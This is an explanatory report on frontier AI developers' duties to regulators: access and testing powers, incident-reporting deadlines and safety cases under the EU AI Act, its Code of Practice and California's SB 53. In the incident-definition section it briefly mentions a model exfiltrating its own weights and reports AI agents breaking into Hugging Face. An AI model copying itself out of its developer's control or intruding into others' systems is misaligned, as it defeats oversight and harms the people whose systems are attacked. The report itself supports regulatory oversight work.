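# Frontier AI developers' duties to regulators: access, incident reporting and safety cases

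## What regulators need to know, and the three ways of finding out

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For most of the field's history, governments learned about these models from what the companies chose to publish. Since 2025, the European Union, several American states and several Asian countries have enacted or brought into force laws that require developers to give public authorities certain information about their models and what goes wrong with them. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and in California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

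Most of these duties fall into three types. Regulator access is a public authority's ability to obtain documents, test a model, or examine a developer's systems and staff. Incident reporting is the developer's duty to notify an authority when something goes wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### The information gap

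A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model scored on internal tests, but outsiders mostly do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, lists this asymmetry among the main obstacles to sensible policy. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

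The gap is widest for models in internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internally deployed models produce none of these signals. Such models may also be riskier to run. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data,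 and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then compels disclosure, then checks compliance. For an internal model, only the developer has the facts needed for the first step: how much computation went into training, what the model can do, and what the company uses it for. A stronger power to demand documents does not solve this problem, because the regulator needs those facts before it can use the power. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would need to know whom to ask. A company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years,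 and nobody would find out unless an employee talked or the company released the system. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a catastrophically dangerous model could reach the public before officials knew it existed.

Developers also have little reason to volunteer bad news. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which early signs of most hazards are visible almost only to developers, who have the weakest institutional incentive to report them. Outsiders who could judge the harm cannot see the event that triggered it. This is an argument for compulsory reporting.

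However, regulators also need some information that nobody has. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. Companies also miss problems once their systems are in operation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A duty to disclose gives the state what the company already knows, and it produces new knowledge only if it also requires the company to investigate.

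### What each duty can reveal

The three duties differ in who has to make the first move, and this largely determines what each can bring to light.

| Duty | What starts it | Who speaks first | What the developer hands over | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator access | A demand from the authority | The authority | Documents, answers, use of the model, sight of systems and staff | The authority's experts, or evaluators it appoints |
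| Incident reporting | An event that meets a legal definition | The developer | An account of the event, the system and the harm | The developer decides whether the event qualifies; the authority decides what to do about it |
| Safety case | A decision to train, use or release a model | The developer | An argument with its supporting evidence | A regulator, an outside reviewer or the developer's own management |

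Access can give regulators the most detailed information, since officials may look at raw test results or try the model themselves. Its weakness is the circularity described above. Registration helps a little by telling the regulator which companies to question, although it does not show which models each company runs internally.

Through incident reports, regulators learn of failures without having to ask, but they don't learn about the months of ordinary operation beforehand. There is also no agreement on what the reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish reports detailed enough for an investigator to work out the cause, reports that only flag an event for investigation, and reports used to look for patterns across many events. Each purpose requires different information. Under the European Commission's draft template, developers first give a likely cause and leave the definitive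 one to a final report, while the OECD's framework includes detailed categories of cause from the outset.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show why the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas access leaves an inspector to find the flaw. The case is worth little unless someone competent reviews it, and the *International AI Safety Report* found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

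### Reporting, sharing and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of information among companies, researchers and governments to prevent harm. Incident reporting is one-way, from a developer to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it, though people often use the term loosely for any flow of information about AI failures. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, often in real time.

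If a thief copies a model's weights, cutting off the thief's access is response, notifying the authority is reporting, and warning other developers about the method of attack is sharing. A company could do any one of these well and neglect the other two.

The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for defined safety and security purposes. The forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties, and that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form is designed for finished investigations. It adds that a legal duty to report does not give the receiving authority the capacity to act on the reports.

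More contentiously, it advises keeping mandatory definitions narrow and leaving most near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) to voluntary sharing. Too many reports can bury the important ones. But the advice comes from companies that would have to file the reports, and the forum's members have so far shared information among themselves, while sharing with government partners is still only planned. Sidhu and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as taking the opposite view, that developers should have to report all incidents, including near misses.

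### Five questions, and the example of aviation

Five questions make it possible to compare duties that otherwise look quite different:

1. Trigger: what sets the duty off? It may be an event, a demand, a planned release, a date in the calendar or the size of a training run.
2. Deadline: how long does the developer have, and does the clock start at the event or at its discovery?
3. Content: what must the developer hand over, a summary or the evidence beneath it?
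4. Power to verify: can the authority, or an independent auditor, check whether the account is true and complete?
5. Penalty: what happens to a developer that stays silent, reports late or misleads?

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats the European Union's present rules on mandatory occurrence reporting in civil aviation, adopted in 2014, as a possible model for AI. Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence broadly. It includes any event that could endanger an aircraft if not corrected, so two airliners passing too close can count even if everyone lands safely. Pilots, controllers and engineers have 72 hours to report, and their organisation then has 72 hours from learning of the event to notify the authority. If the organisation identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results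 within three months.

For verification, aviation authorities can audit the records that manufacturers must keep throughout the life of their software, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes. Independent bodies investigate accidents. Member states set the penalties for breaking the reporting rules.

The system also protects the people who report, since the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. European authorities normally may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they learned of only through a report, but this does not protect wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The agency that collects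 the reports is therefore separate from the one that can suspend a pilot's licence. Pilots and controllers can report near misses to the system without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025).

*Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to bring both features into European AI law by separating reporting from liability and giving investigations to an independent body. The first is hard to transfer because a frontier developer is a company reporting on itself, whereas a pilot who reports a slip is an individual. A generous immunity could remove the penalty that makes the company report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose combining safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part with sanctions for negligent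 or deliberate misreporting. They also warn that compulsory disclosure of test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

The AI field has not had the decades that aviation has had to agree on what counts as a dangerous event, and most official definitions of an AI incident still require actual harm. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries covered in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

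### Computing power as a legal trigger

Before any of these duties can apply, a law has to identify the developers it binds. Several do so by the amount of computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. For the common transformer design, engineers estimate the total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens comes to about $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

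That would fall just short of California's threshold of $10^{26}$ and well above the EU's $10^{25}$. The two thresholds also have different legal effects. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run above the threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its test results and number of business users.

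A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. But it is a crude proxy for danger. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers a question, which the *International AI Safety Report* warns may weaken thresholds based on training compute alone. The developer also keeps the records of how much compute it used, so the threshold does nothing by itself to close the information gap.

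### Earlier attempts, 2023 to 2025

The first American step was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, among other things. Eight more companies joined that September. No regulator was assigned to check compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

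President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made part of this mandatory. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations were to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. For models trained mainly on genetic sequence data, the threshold was $10^{23}$. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify exactly what the reports must contain.

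The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024. The rule, which Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* summarises, would have required quarterly notices covering plans for the next six months, with follow-up questions from the bureau. It also covered computing clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete a $10^{26}$-operation training run in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Reports from hardware owners would have given the government a second source of information about large training runs.

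The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, revived early government access on a voluntary basis. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), the new order invites developers to provide their most powerful models 30 days before release, and an earlier draft reportedly set the period at up to 90 days.

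At the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, the written policies by which they assess and reduce severe risks. They agreed to name thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Several leading developers published them, though the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The Seoul text contained no penalty, but later laws made safety frameworks compulsory.

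California's SB 1047 came closest to a full set of legal duties. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

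Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was published in June 2025 and described a system for reporting adverse events as a critical first step towards using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept the compute threshold and the incident reports but dropped the compulsory audit.

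## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build such products. The heaviest duties in that chapter fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A provider is a company that develops a model and supplies it in the EU under its own name, wherever it is based.

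Only the Commission can enforce this chapter, and it does so through the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the timetable. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained its powers to demand information, test models and impose fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as work on the same model, so a new version of an old model seems to get the 2027 deadline too.

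### Telling the Commission that a model exists

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes $10^{25}$ operations, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it if the estimate passes the threshold. The notice states the figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it. The total includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the provider later discards, but excludes compute used only to test the model.

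A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses the risk and that the safeguards are part of managing it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

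The notices tell the Commission whom to ask, although it has to learn of a missing notice from somewhere else.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must include how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 53(3) also requires all providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities. It sets no deadline and does not specify what cooperation involves, so it mostly supports the more specific powers described below.

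Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as its release and use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures.
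- It must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article contains no test scores, security levels or reporting deadlines in days. It also does not give the AI Office a veto over release, so a provider that has notified the Commission can put its model on the market without waiting for approval.

These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. A provider therefore cannot wait until the week of release to do its first risk assessment. How far the Act applies to models that a company never releases is less clear.

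### Requests for documents and information

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

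The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a collaborative and staged approach, with informal contact during training, so the AI Office may learn much of what it knows from conversations that never lead to formal requests.

The Commission can ask a provider for information, such as how it tests for a given risk, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the information it receives is still the company's own account.

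### Testing the model directly

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check a provider's compliance, but only when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without having to show that it requested information first.

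The article mentions access through application programming interfaces, the channels by which software sends queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. Under its terms, access can include:

- internal access, beyond what customers get;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
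- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone interacts with it.

The regulation also allows the Commission to ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and does not limit access to that. The Commission could plausibly ask to test the "helpful-only" versions that companies run internally alongside the version that customers use, since it regards the different stages of a model's development as one model.

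A provider could technically comply but make the evaluation useless, for example by supplying a connection too slow to run thousands of queries. The regulation therefore lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and bars the provider from imposing constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of what the evaluators do, where this is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, because the logs could show the provider which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for.

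The evaluators can be AI Office staff or independent experts whom the Commission appoints. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, use the EU's procurement procedure, or directly appoint members of its scientific panel. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months. It must also assess the expert's information security. The provider can object to an appointment if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

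The Commission has to take an expert's contract with a developer into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban would have been hard to apply because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it largely by working with their developers. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that the supply of external evaluators is still developing.

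Articles 91 to 93 do not empower the Commission to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff. An evaluator may therefore see a model's weights without being able to question the engineer who decided it was safe to release.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also lets outside scientists prompt the Commission to use these powers. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to.

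The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment on 2 June 2026, two months before enforcement began.

The panel can use information that it gathered on its own initiative, so it might raise a problem that the provider has not reported. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if it needs that information for its work. The Act also lets companies that build products on a model lodge a complaint against the model's provider. Neither the panel nor these companies can compel disclosure themselves.

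### Corrective measures, confidentiality and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to mitigate a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores one of these requests risks a fine. A provider may also offer its own commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

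The compliance clause in Article 93 leaves a gap by naming Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission would therefore normally have to evaluate a model before it could order better safeguards under Article 93. It could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or ask it to restrict the model, for which Article 93 requires only that the restriction be necessary and appropriate.

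The 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can go as far as preventing a provider from making a model available. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If a model were dangerous but its provider had complied with every duty, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

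Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and there are four grounds:

- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
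- it failed to answer a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- it failed to give access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is the same for all four. A provider that expects an evaluation to reveal a serious infringement therefore faces the same maximum for refusing access as for the infringement itself. However, the refusal would be a further offence, and the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of each infringement when it sets the fine.

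Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must act within five years of the conduct, but each investigative step restarts this period, up to a general limit of ten years.

Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including a provider's source code and trade secrets. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. According to Recital 167, the aim is trustful cooperation between the authorities. The rules also cover public and national security, which would be at stake if someone stole model weights from an evaluator.

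Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if the exchange is necessary and the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An incident report sent to the Commission does not automatically reach an American or British authority, even if the incident happened in that authority's country.

### The Code's framework and model report

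Because Article 55 is general, the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to comply. The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters are Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was one of the chairs of the expert groups that wrote the Safety and Security chapter. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, described that chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

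Signatories first commit to a Safety and Security Framework, their version of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. In it, the company must define risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and explain how it decides whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. It must also specify when it will run further tests and who inside the company is responsible. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew up an annotated outline of such a framework. The outline also covers safety margins, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and readiness to respond to serious incidents.

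Every signatory must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and review the framework at least once a year.

The framework applies to the company as a whole. For each model, the signatory also writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the model and its capabilities, how the company tested it, and what safeguards it has. It includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so officials can compare them with the company's summary.

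The most important part of the Code's Model Report is the justification for releasing the model. The signatory must explain in detail why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, although the Code does not use the term or prescribe how to structure the argument.

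If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company provides an interim version with its justification for release. Signatories update the reports when they have grounds to believe that the justification has weakened, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office may first see the justification on the day of release, so its review will often come after the public has started using the model.

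### External evaluation

The Code also commits signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own testers. A signatory can skip this step for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and in good faith but found no suitable evaluator, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it estimates the risk.

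The Model Report includes any reports by the external evaluators, as well as the company's reasons for choosing them. If the company used none, it must explain which exception applies.

The developer selects these evaluators, agrees the terms with them and usually pays them, whereas the experts under Article 92 work for the Commission and can have access that the developer did not want to give. The Code is likely to produce many more evaluations, because it applies to ordinary releases, while an Article 92 evaluation is a separate investigation. But an evaluator who depends on developers for future work has a reason to soften criticism.

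The second exception could become a large one if evaluators remain scarce. The Commission plans to consider the field's immaturity when enforcing the rules, and it may work out a common approach for external evaluators. A company could thus comply for some time without much outside testing if it documents its search for evaluators.

### A definition written for AI systems

The duty to report serious incidents relies on a definition that fits models badly. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

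- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This works reasonably well for the high-risk systems the legislators had in mind. If a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the hospital knows which product it used and can tell the manufacturer. But the provider of the underlying model may be several contracts away and may not know that the hospital exists, let alone whether the model, the software around it or the doctor caused the mistake.

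Harm may also come long after the event that makes it possible. If thieves copy a model's weights, or the model copies its own weights to an outside server, there are no immediate deaths or infrastructure failures. On a literal reading, the provider would have nothing to report until someone used the copied model to cause one of the four harms, when it would be too late to prevent it.

The European Commission's first guidance on serious incidents, a draft from September 2025, covers high-risk systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes the reporting duty for models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* also notes this exclusion.

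The official reading for models is instead in paragraph 103 of the July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, where the AI Office changes the literal definition in two ways. It counts incidents and malfunctions of a general-purpose *model* that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the four outcomes. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of its parameters, in which someone takes the weights or the model itself sends them out.

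The AI Office treats breaches as reportable even without any of the four harms, because breaches may bear on two other duties in Article 55, to mitigate systemic risk and to protect the model. This makes practical sense, since the Office can hardly supervise a provider's security if it never hears about a theft. It is less clear that the text of Article 3(49) allows this.

The wider reading still leaves out most near misses. If a provider finds that its model will give usable instructions for a weapon and fixes the fault before anyone exploits it, no listed harm or security breach has occurred. Paragraph 103 also does not explain when a breach is "serious", or whether a cyberattack "related to the model" includes one that a model carries out on another company. Such an attack occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

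The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores paragraph 103 takes a risk. A company fined for concealing a theft of weights could argue in court that the legal definition requires harm. Even if the company won on that point, the Commission might still have a case that the company had failed to protect the model.

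### Reporting deadlines under the Code

Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. They depend on what happened:

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
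| Serious harm to health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days correspond to those in Article 73 of the Act for high-risk systems. The Code adds a five-day limit, which has no counterpart in Article 73, for the kind of event that the statutory definition does not cover.

The reporting period generally starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident occurs. A company that monitors its models poorly may learn of an incident late and still report on time. To limit this, signatories commit to look for incidents beyond their own systems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the measures, which include following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and giving users, downstream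 developers and third parties clear ways to report problems.

The reports cover when the incident began and ended, what harm it caused and to whom, the chain of events, which model was involved and the evidence of its role. The signatory also describes what it has done or plans to do in response, and what it recommends the authorities do. A root-cause analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any failure of the safeguards. The signatory can submit its first report before finishing this analysis.

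If the signatory's monitoring has detected a pattern that is probably connected to the incident, such as a series of earlier near misses, the signatory adds it to the file at this point. The AI Office would therefore learn of these near misses only after a serious incident had occurred.

While an incident is unresolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If a signatory learns on 1 September that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, its first report is due by 3 September and its first update by 1 October. If engineers resolve the incident on 10 October, the final report is due by 9 December.

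Theft of model weights fits this schedule less well, because the company can fix the security flaw within a day but cannot get the stolen copy back. If "resolved" means that the danger has passed, the company could be sending updates indefinitely. If it means that the company has repaired its own systems, the company may file its final report before anyone knows what the thieves did with the model.

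On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for serious incident reports, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Providers send the completed form through EU SEND, a secure platform. EU SEND also receives notifications, frameworks and Model Reports, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

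Reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law-firm network act legal compares this principle with the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions. It doubts, however, that the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, it offers less protection than European aviation law gives people who report their own mistakes. The AI Office could read a provider's root-cause analysis and then request the documents it needs to establish an infringement.

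### Who signed, and what the others must do

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's page, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, lists Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Amazon and Anthropic also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The list the Commission published that August included no Chinese developers.

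A signatory can use its adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, because the AI Office and the member states' board have assessed the Code as adequate. The Commission then focuses on checking whether the company keeps its commitments. However, adherence does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies have yet to complete for these models, can do that. The Commission also cannot fine a company just for breaking a commitment in the Code. It would have to show that the company had breached the Act itself.

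Signing the code may reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Under its more cautious guidelines, the Commission "may" treat them as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's, which in effect makes the Code the benchmark for non-signatories too. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how these companies work.

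For incident reports, though, the only deadline that binds a non-signatory is "without undue delay". If Meta discovered that someone had stolen the weights of a closed model, the Code's five-day limit would not bind it directly. The Commission could cite the Code as evidence of what counts as prompt reporting, but it would have to persuade the Court that reporting on the sixth or tenth day was undue delay. The AI Act also allows the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity across the EU and remove this difference between signatories and non-signatories.

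## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It gives the state far fewer powers than the EU's AI Act gives the Commission. Developers must report certain incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but they do not need approval to release a model, and the Act creates no power to inspect or test one. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that share its definition of a reportable incident, so any gap in that definition affects all three laws.

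### Who owes what

The Act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other training after the original run, so a model can cross the threshold months after its developer first built it. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

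| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report | Publish basic facts about a model by the day of release | Add summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
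| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| False statements | Make none about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish them, and tell them their rights | Also run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

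A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must therefore report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. For large developers, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €500 million is 3% of turnover.

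### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company chooses what to write on each subject, since the Act sets no capability thresholds or minimum level of security.

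A company must follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which at least lets outsiders see when it lowers its standards.

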